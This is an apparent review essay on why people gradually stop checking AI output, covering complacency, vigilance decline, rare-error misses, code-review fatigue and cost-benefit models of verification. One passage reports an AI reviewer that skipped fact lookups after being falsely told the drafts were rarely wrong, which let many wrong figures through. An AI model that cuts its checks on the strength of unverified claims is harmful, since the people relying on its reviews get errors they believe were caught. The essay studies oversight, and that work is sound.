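Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both problems and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. People must divide limited attention between tasks, and a system that usually works gives them a reason to direct it elsewhere. In the gauge experiment, that means looking at the gauges less. With a decision aid, it can mean never opening the information that would contradict the advice, or opening it without taking it in, as some participants did in the prescribing experiment.

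The model also has a feedback loop in which the tendency to look away grows as long as nothing seems to go wrong and weakens when the person notices a failure. A lapse in attention does harm only if the system fails during the lapse, so people can be complacent for a long time without their results showing it. For example, someone who has approved a hundred correct AI drafts without reading them has the same record as someone who read every word.

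The explanation that other tasks draw attention away from checking fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. If it is right, checking should fade fastest among people who use AI during other work, such as a programmer with several changes to approve before a deadline. A reviewer whose only task is to audit one document may not become less careful for this reason, though they may still tire.

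According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects experts, persists despite training and instructions, and occurs in teams as well as individuals. Adding a second reviewer may therefore help less than expected.

### Counting successes and failures

Several researchers have tried to describe mathematically how trust follows a system's record. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant and modeled their trust as a combination of their earlier trust, the plant's performance and its recent faults. In 2021 Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang proposed a model in which a person keeps something like a running count of successes and failures. If successes and failures count equally, the model comes down to one formula:

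m = (n₀ × m₀ + s) / (n₀ + t)

Here m is trust, meaning how likely the person thinks the next output is to be correct. The person started with an expectation of m₀ and has since seen t outputs, s of them correct. The quantity n₀ measures how firm the starting expectation was, as the number of outputs it is worth. Someone with an m₀ of 70% and an n₀ of 10 behaves as if they had already seen ten outputs, seven of them correct. The table shows how three invented people would respond to an unbroken run of correct outputs.

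| Starting expectation (m₀) | Firmness (n₀) | After 5 successes | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 40 | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 10 | 93% | 97% | 98% |

Early outputs affect trust the most. For the person in the top row, the first success raises trust by 2.7 percentage points and the fiftieth by less than a tenth of a point.

The formula describes trust, so predicting checking also requires a rule for when people stop. Suppose that all three people stop checking once they expect at least 90% of outputs to be correct. The person in the top row stops after 20 successes, the one in the middle row stops after 80, and the one in the bottom row never starts checking. That last person follows the same rule as the others but looks just like someone who decides at once, or before reading anything. There is therefore no single number of outputs after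 which people stop checking, because the number depends on what they expected and how sure of it they were.

Guo and Yang also let failures count for more than successes. If one failure counts as much as five successes, a mistake after 50 good outputs lowers the first person's trust from 95% to 88%, about what it was after 14 good outputs. In 2017, Kun Yu and colleagues had people use systems of different accuracy and found that failures changed their trust more than successes did. Trust also changed more slowly as people became familiar with a system, as the formula implies.

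However, a running count does not explain the gauge experiment well. By that count, people should have trusted the 87.5% system most, the variable system less, and the 56.25% system least. If trust drives monitoring, detection should have been worst with the 87.5% system and best with the 56.25% one. Instead, it was best with the variable system and about equally poor with the other two. To fit these results, a model would also have to include how much a system's performance varies, since people seem to watch an unpredictable system more closely than a predictable one that fails just as often.

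### Learning how accurate an AI is

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how closely people follow a formula of this kind when they use an AI assistant. They gave 240 adults in the United States ten questions in each of three tasks. They scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on whether sentences were grammatical, 60% on planning a day's travel, and 90% on questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer alongside the AI's and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

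To measure how firm each person's starting expectation was, the researchers asked at the beginning of each task what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong. A large expected shift implies a weak starting expectation. People's actual beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the formula prescribed. That figure was between 47% and 49% when the researchers handled inconsistent answers in other ways.

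Learning at half speed, the person in the top row of the table would reach about 75% after 5 successes, 83% after 20 and 88% after 50. They would need about 82 successes to reach 90%, instead of 20. This suggests that checking should fade slowly, at least among people who start out unsure. But slow learning also applies to failures, so someone who already trusts an AI too much will be slow to notice that it has become less accurate.

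People also carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, they began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the assistant's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. Participants couldn't know that, though, and it seems reasonable to expect an assistant that does one job well to be fairly good at others. Either way, good results in one kind of work may lead people to check less in another. Someone whose chatbot has fixed their grammar for months may be less careful about checking its first answer to a legal question.

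Higher estimates of the AI's accuracy led people to delegate more, while greater confidence in their own ability led them to delegate less. Each 10-point rise in the estimate increased the odds of delegating by roughly 17% to 20%. At that rate, a person who delegates half of their questions when they expect 70% accuracy would delegate about 60% when they expect 95%. This looks more like a gradual decline in checking than a point at which people stop.

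The experiment provides less evidence about checking itself, because participants chose between their own answer and the AI's and could not verify either. Each run lasted only ten questions, and each level of accuracy was used in only one task, so apparent effects of accuracy could be effects of the task. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question. People using a chatbot at work seldom do, so they estimate its accuracy from the errors they happen to catch.

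### When watching less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with three tasks sometimes has to look away from the gauges, and will miss some brief malfunctions even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should look and show that they looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that using the term blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

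In 2015, track workers on a British railway near Doncaster walked back from a job while trains were still running, according to Aerossurance. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and that time a train nearly hit them. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, but that label explains little about why one uneventful walk was enough to reassure them. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed asking instead what risk people perceived and how much of it they were willing to accept.

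Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing benchmark for the gauge experiment. When they had earlier repeated the experiment with eye tracking, people with the constant, highly reliable system looked at the gauges least and missed the most failures. They then measured how performance on each of the three tasks depended on how often a person looked at it, and calculated the division of attention that would minimize the total loss. This meant looking at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel task every 8.5 seconds.

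People with the constant, highly reliable system did worse by this standard than the other groups, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have had the opposite effect. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor detection. If they are right, the best-known demonstration that monitoring fades with experience may instead show people who divided their attention badly at first and gradually improved.

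Their benchmark is open to question, though, because it counted the share of failures a person missed rather than the number. Missing both of two failures incurred the same loss as missing all seven of seven, so the best strategy came out almost the same for the 87.5% system as for the 56.25% one. If each missed failure does equal harm, people should look less often at a more reliable system, and the people with the highly reliable system were closer to the best strategy than the calculation implies.

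Other researchers have avoided part of this problem by measuring checking directly. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 people a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They compared the readings people looked at with those needed to confirm each diagnosis. People looked at too few, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. This is better evidence of complacency than missed failures alone, because it shows that people accepted advice they hadn't verified. But full verification isn't always worth the effort.

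Moray and Inagaki's objection mainly affects how we should judge a decline in checking, and has less effect on whether we should expect one. Someone who checks an AI less after learning that it is reliable is doing what the counting formula would lead them to do. Checking less is most dangerous when the record they learned from shows fewer mistakes than the AI really makes, or when they apply that record to work where mistakes are rarer but far more harmful.

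### Predictions about checking AI output

If checking fades because good results accumulate, it should depend more on the number of outputs than on the time elapsed. Fifty good answers spread over a week should reduce checking about as much as fifty in an afternoon, and a night's rest should not restore it. Checking should fall fastest early in the run and then level off. People who start out suspicious should keep checking longer than people who start with high hopes.

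Checking should also decline faster for steadier systems. Users will probably stop checking a chatbot sooner if it makes the same small share of errors every day than if it has good days and bad days, even if the overall number of errors is the same. The effect depends on the variation people can see. A model that writes equally well whether it is right or wrong will look steady even if its accuracy varies from topic to topic, so its users would have little reason to stay alert.

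The gauge experiment can't show whether checking fades with the number of outputs or with time, because everyone saw 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. But the number of successes did differ. By the 20-minute mark, people with the 87.5% system had seen 28 successes and those with the 56.25% system had seen 18. If successes made people less watchful, the first group should have become less watchful sooner. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but with six people in each, they could easily have missed one.

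## The view that attention runs down and rare errors go unseen

A person who distrusts an AI system and means to check everything it produces may still miss more of its errors as a session goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the 1940s in people who watch for rare events, such as blips on a radar screen. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Both effects occur in experiments with no machine to trust. If they also affect people who read AI output, distrust won't be enough to keep those people from missing errors.

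### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He designed a test that was easy at any moment but lasted up to two hours. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial in equal steps, one every second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes.

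People watching Mackworth's clock missed about 16% of the skips in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half hours, so most of the decline came early. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break after the first half hour led to a full recovery.

Some participants also had to wait for a phone message. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's studies, while interruptions and feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Telling someone to review carefully may have equally little effect after they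 have spent an hour checking AI drafts.

### Exhaustion or boredom

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* groups most theories of why attention declines into two families. Resource depletion theories hold that watching is stressful, demanding work that drains a limited supply of mental resources. The other family holds that watching is so undemanding that people's minds wander.

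The best evidence that attention runs down is that faster and harder tasks often produce a real loss of ability. In a 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, people listened either for a tone hidden in noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual. Their sensitivity declined only when the sounds came quickly (30 a minute instead of 15) and listeners had to compare each one with their memory of the usual tone. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them.

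However, people can recover faster than they should if attention were a supply that runs out. In Mackworth's study, one phone call was enough for them to recover. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras found that people who twice paused for a short memory task during a long session showed no decline. Klein and Feltmate think each theory is partly right and several causes often operate together. Readers of AI output should tire fastest on dense material if depletion is the cause, but if boredom is the cause, they are more likely to miss errors in smooth, easy text that has had nothing wrong in it for pages.

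Researchers also disagree about whether people lose sensitivity to the targets or only become more reluctant to report them. *Beyond detection rate* points out that many vigilance studies don't distinguish between the two because they report only detection rates. Reluctance clearly plays a part, since John Swets found in a 1977 review that people consistently demand more evidence as time passes. When their sensitivity also fell, it fell by about 20%.

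Even that loss of sensitivity may be partly an illusion. People watching for rare events seldom raise false alarms, so when they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, and the usual formulas count this as lost sensitivity. David Thomson and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 by asking people to watch for names of four-legged animals. They included tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs, to produce more false alarms. Comparing responses to the real targets and the tempting ones, they found that people had become more cautious but no worse at telling them apart. Other analyses point to lapses, in which a person stops paying attention altogether for a while and reports nothing.

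People may also become more cautious because they are learning. Angus Craig argued in 1978, from 30 published studies, that participants at first expect too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. This resembles the running count of successes and failures in Guo and Yang's model of trust. If Craig is right, part of the vigilance decrement is learning and has little to do with tiredness. But in Mackworth's experiment a half-hour break restored performance completely, even though a break shouldn't make people forget how rare the skips are.

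### One failure in half an hour

Robert Molloy and Parasuraman brought the two lines of research together in 1996. They used a flight simulation like the one Parasuraman and colleagues had used to compare constant and variable automation, but the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only watched the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

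People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's one failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Detection also declined over time on the simple vigilance task, but Molloy and Parasuraman did not report a decline for the group that only watched the gauges.

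Learned trust could explain the result for the people with three tasks, since a failure in the last ten minutes follows at least 20 minutes of good performance. It is a less likely explanation for the decline on the simple task, which was an ordinary test of vigilance, so that decline is better evidence that attention can run down without reliance on a machine. People who only watched the gauges showed no decline, which suggests that half an hour of monitoring doesn't always wear people down, even when they have nothing else to do.

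*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, a missed target that 34% of participants caught and a false alarm that 67% caught. A false alarm gives people something to look at and reject, but they have to notice a missed target unprompted. An AI draft can likewise state something false or leave out something important, and the omission may be much harder to catch.

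The experiment shows how poorly people can monitor a system that almost never fails. But it didn't compare early failures with late ones or include a less reliable system, so it can't show whether people missed the failures because they were tired, because they trusted the automation, or because failures were so rare.

### Why rare things are easy to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied rarity by having people look for tools among other objects in simulated X-rays of luggage and varying how many of the bags contained one. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

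| Bags containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

If AI errors work the same way, people checking a better model will miss a larger share of its errors but fewer errors in total. A manager who tracked only the detection rate might conclude that review was failing even though fewer mistakes were getting through. The larger share matters if people give the better model riskier work, because each missed error may then do more harm.

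*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls the effect very robust and notes that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible. Drivers are less likely to notice a road hazard when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known results to a clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases as a separate set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

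People can also miss a rare kind of target while they keep finding more common ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, someone who regularly catches a chatbot's wrong dates may still miss a rarer error, such as an invented court ruling.

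### Stopping early, raising the bar or drifting off

People could miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon or because they need more evidence before they report one. A reader might stop before reaching a wrong figure, or see it, find it slightly odd and let it pass. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need more evidence. Cox also notes that people typically spend less time on searches that find nothing, which suggests that they stop earlier. Eye-tracking studies have found that people often fail to look at rare targets and are more likely to dismiss the ones they do look at.

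Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed a simpler explanation in 2007. After pressing the "no" key repeatedly, people may press it again out of habit and realize a moment later that they were wrong. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last response, participants caught such mistakes, and rare targets were no longer especially hard to find. Hasty responses explain some misses but not the whole effect. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people searching more realistic images of luggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, making people respond more slowly or search in pairs didn't help either.

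Mind wandering may explain missed targets better than their rarity does. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, knowing how often the T appeared did little to improve their predictions of misses.

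Dewis and colleagues are right not to claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect. They compared each person's focused and distracted searches thousands of times, but they compared the two frequencies only between groups of 27 and 33 people, so the experiment could easily have underestimated the effect of frequency. They also didn't control when people's minds wandered. On the other hand, the questions may have brought people back to the task, in which case mind wandering impairs searches more outside the laboratory. If boredom causes both the vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect, a person reading mostly correct AI text is exposed to both at once.

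Rarity doesn't always make people more lenient. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots in a series running from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. When unethical research proposals became rarer, people likewise counted a wider range of proposals as unethical. Whether a paragraph is misleading is also a matter of degree, unlike whether a percentage is correct. As AI output improves, readers may overlook a larger share of its wrong figures while objecting to wording they once accepted.

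Higher stakes can partly offset the difficulty of finding rare errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people got better at finding rare targets when rewards differed between targets, but frequency had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Even when people know an error would be serious, its rarity may therefore influence their search more than its seriousness does.

### Text that stays on the page

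Mackworth's results are hard to apply to reading because a wrong sentence stays on the page, whereas a skipped step on his clock is gone in a second. After reviewing the evidence in 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. If that holds for text, the classic vigilance decrement may not apply to reading at all. However, the more recent *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* notes that the decline can occur even when people have a chance to confirm or correct their responses.

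The prevalence effect should carry over more easily. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people screening images, unlike people in vigilance experiments, can examine each one until they choose to move on, and readers can do the same with text. But unlike someone looking for a tool, who knows what tools look like, someone reading an AI-written report doesn't know what form an error will take. Many errors aren't visible in the text, so a tired reader could attend to every sentence and still miss one by not bothering to open a source.

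### Reviewing code written by AI

Some of the best evidence about long, self-paced checking comes from code review, in which one programmer reads another's proposed changes before approving them. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two studies that found review becomes less effective as changes get larger. Under Google's guidelines, 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. A common rule that reviewers should stop after 60 to 90 minutes comes from a study of reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. Large changes take longer to review and are harder to understand, so these findings don't show that reviewers get tired.

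*First Come First Served* (2022) comes closer to testing this by varying the order of files. Its 106 participants reviewed code with two defects planted in different files, and some saw one of the files first while the others saw it last. Position made no difference to finding one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. The study also found that earlier files received more comments in 219,476 real sets of changes, even after adjusting for factors such as the number of added lines. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) identifies file order as a neglected influence on the quality of reviews. Attention evidently can fade within a single review, but the different results for the two defects suggest that the effect depends on the kind of error. Reviewers might also put less effort into later files because they expect the important changes to come first.

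AI has given reviewers more to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Of the 322 who compared how review felt before and after AI-assisted coding, 56% said it now drained them more, and 24% disagreed. Some 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One developer said that "a switch flipped" and the patience to read line by line was gone. On other questions, 60% said they got oversized changes more often than before, and 13% said less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47%, by their own account, and less common for 19%.

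These results reflect badly on the kind of product Microsoft sells, so a commercial slant seems unlikely. But they describe how people feel about months of work under growing pressure to review faster. They don't show how many errors reviewers missed or whether they missed more at the end of a session.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' public comments, suggests that reading AI code is tiring because reviewers have to work out what the code is meant to do, sometimes with no human author who knows. One commenter felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long. According to the theory, skepticism makes people review AI code more deeply, which makes review more effective but less efficient. If deeper reading is also more draining, distrust might improve checking at first but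 wear reviewers out sooner. This is speculative, but it would count against the idea that the most suspicious readers can keep checking longest.

### Separating tiredness from trust

If people miss errors because their attention has run down, they should start to miss more within minutes and catch more again after a break, even though their opinion of the AI hasn't changed. If they miss errors because they have learned to trust the AI, that trust should still be there after a night's rest.

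By that standard, some evidence from code review counts against fatigue. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 reviewers of AI-written code became more likely to approve it as they gained experience over up to several months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a rise in reviewers' approval rates that a straight line fits well. Tiredness that wears off overnight can't easily produce such a trend, though a growing backlog could.

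Rarity is harder to separate from trust. On this view, people will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, even if their trust stays the same. But readers who find fewer errors will usually conclude that the AI is more accurate and trust it more. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving two groups the same reason to distrust a text, planting more errors in one group's version, and comparing only readers who still reported equal trust at the end.

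Outside such an experiment, failing attention may create trust. In the study by Sibley and colleagues, trust in the automation fell among people who noticed its failures and rose among those who didn't. A reader who misses an error because they are tired may be rested the next morning but more trusting than before.

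## The view that people stop when checking no longer pays

If a chatbot gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and each answer takes two minutes to check, a person will spend more than 33 hours, on average, to catch one error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would cause. Trust, boredom and tiredness could lead people to check less than they should, but people might also stop because they judge that the next check isn't likely to prevent enough harm to justify the time it takes.

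The error rate below which checking isn't worth the effort differs from task to task, so the same person might accept a chatbot's restaurant suggestion but check the drug dose it gives them.

### Mazes of different sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's supposed route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

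People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route on the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in large mazes it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Writing the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, presumably because the list took so much effort to follow. In a group of 15 people who saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

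People will evidently give up some pay to make checking easier. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits, worth at most ten cents, for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

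The AI was right equally often in every version, so its record can't explain why people accepted its mistakes more often in some mazes than in others. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people stop checking after a certain number of good outputs. But Vasconcelos and colleagues measured agreement rather than checking, and someone who accepts a wrong exit from a large maze may have tried to trace the route and failed. Ability alone doesn't explain the results, though, since people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was higher.

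### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. The paper compares solving a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A passage from a trusted source is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is favorable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

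Fok and Weld listed 29 results from experiments that tested whether a person given AI advice and explanations made better decisions than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not let people verify the advice, and the pair did not do better. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair did better. In the other three, the pair did better without a verifiable explanation, but it had also done better with no explanation at all. The pattern is striking, although they decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published.

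In the invented paragraph about library loans, checking the percentage takes seconds, while checking the figures behind it could take an hour. A reader who weighs the time a check takes against its benefit might do the division every time and never ask for the library's records, however long the AI has gone without an error.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how a decision turns out. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on a rare occasion when it is wrong, this counts as overreliance under the usual definition, even though following the AI was still the better choice. They propose calling reliance appropriate when a person goes with whichever is expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI's. By that standard, a missed error doesn't show that someone should have checked.

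### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the other 32.

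The table leaves out the group with the perfect AI. Its figures come from Dell'Acqua's statistical estimates, which adjust for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed its recommendations more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference may be better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by the better one making them lazy. Weighing a doubtful recommendation against one's own opinion takes time. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

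The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = .52). The weaker AI's advantage was clearer (p ≈ .05) on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence. The 53% figure is also surprisingly low. Two people who each answer 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently, would agree about 62% of the time.

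Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by about ten points, so their problem was too much intervention. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in percentages. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

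Dell'Acqua's explanation is a simple model in which a person can either follow the machine or spend a fixed amount of effort to be certain of the right answer. If the person values that effort at a tenth of a correct decision, they investigate only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 10%. A more precise machine leaves fewer such cases, so the person investigates less often. The combined accuracy of person and machine can therefore fall as the machine improves, before rising again as the machine approaches perfection.

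### How long it pays to search

People can usually check more or less thoroughly, unlike in Dell'Acqua's model, where effort is all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo treats checking as a search that a person can continue for as long as they like. The mathematics comes from Bernard Koopman, who wrote a 1946 report for the US Navy on how to search for hidden targets.

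Suppose that an AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, a person who searches for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is 5 minutes, a person finds 63% of errors by searching for 5 minutes and 86% by searching for 10. Each further minute helps less than the one before.

Repairing an error takes R minutes, and missing one costs c minutes later on, perhaps of somebody else's time. The expected total is

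V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/k)) + c × e^(−V/k)]

Finding an error saves c − R minutes. At the start of a search, each minute has a chance of about q/k of finding one, so it saves about q(c − R)/k minutes on average. Searching is worthwhile only if that is more than the minute it takes, which means that q must be greater than

q* = k/(c − R)

Above this threshold, each extra minute of searching saves less than the one before. The best time to stop is when another minute saves exactly one minute, which happens when V = k × ln(q/q*).

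In Lijo's example, a search takes 5 minutes on average, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows how long a person should check AIs with different error rates if they know the rate.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts that still have an error afterward |
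|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0.50% |

The last column shows that as the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the same share of drafts goes out with an error, because the person always searches until the remaining chance of one is down to a threshold of 0.85%. A better AI saves them time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the AI's error rate drops below that threshold and the person stops checking. Making errors easier to find would help sooner. If the average search took one minute instead of five, the threshold would be 0.17%, and a fifth as many errors would get through.

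Meanwhile, the detection rate drops from 96% to 15%, although the person is neither tired nor complacent. Moray and Inagaki said researchers need this kind of benchmark before they call anyone complacent. A falling detection rate is a sign of trouble only if it falls further than the AI's improvement and the harm from errors justify.

The constant share depends on the exact shape of the search curve and on the person deciding in advance how long to search. Lijo calculates that if they instead stop at the first error they find, 0.77% of drafts go out with an error when the AI's error rate is 10%, and 0.60% when it is 30%. The curve also implies that enough searching finds every error, which is unrealistic for someone who only rereads a draft, since some errors can't be seen in the text. The model also has no false alarms, so nobody wastes time correcting something that was right.

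### Overtrust is faster and worse

If the AI makes an error in 20% of its drafts but the person believes it does so in only 2%, they check each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8. As a result, 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. The person saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time they no longer spend on repairs, but the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Anyone who measured only how fast the person worked would conclude that trusting the AI had helped.

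Too much distrust does less harm than too much trust. Someone who thinks the AI makes ten times as many errors as it really does loses about 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking. Under the model, people who are unsure how good an AI is should therefore err on the side of suspicion, at least when missing an error is far worse than doing a check.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, so his experiment provides no direct evidence about people. He had one AI model review short financial briefs with nine figures each. He told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, which made a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of its reviews. At a rate of 2%, it looked up none in about three quarters of reviews,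 and from 10% upward it looked up all nine every time.

When 30% of the drafts contained an error but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when he told it the truth. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. The results match the prediction that overtrust is faster and worse, but not the prediction that checking shrinks gradually. They also come from a reviewer whose instructions stated its costs, which people have to guess.

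### From a threshold to a clean run

A person can convert an error-rate threshold into a number of consecutive error-free outputs, though that number depends on how sure they want to be. Suppose they start by considering every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After n outputs without an error, they should expect an error rate of 1/(n + 2). In Lijo's example the threshold is exactly 1/118, so the expected rate reaches it after 116 error-free outputs and falls below it after 117.

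A stricter approach is to require a run of clean outputs long enough to rule out an error rate at or above the threshold. At the threshold rate of 1/118, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (117/118)ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 352. A person would therefore have to check 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI is good enough not to check.

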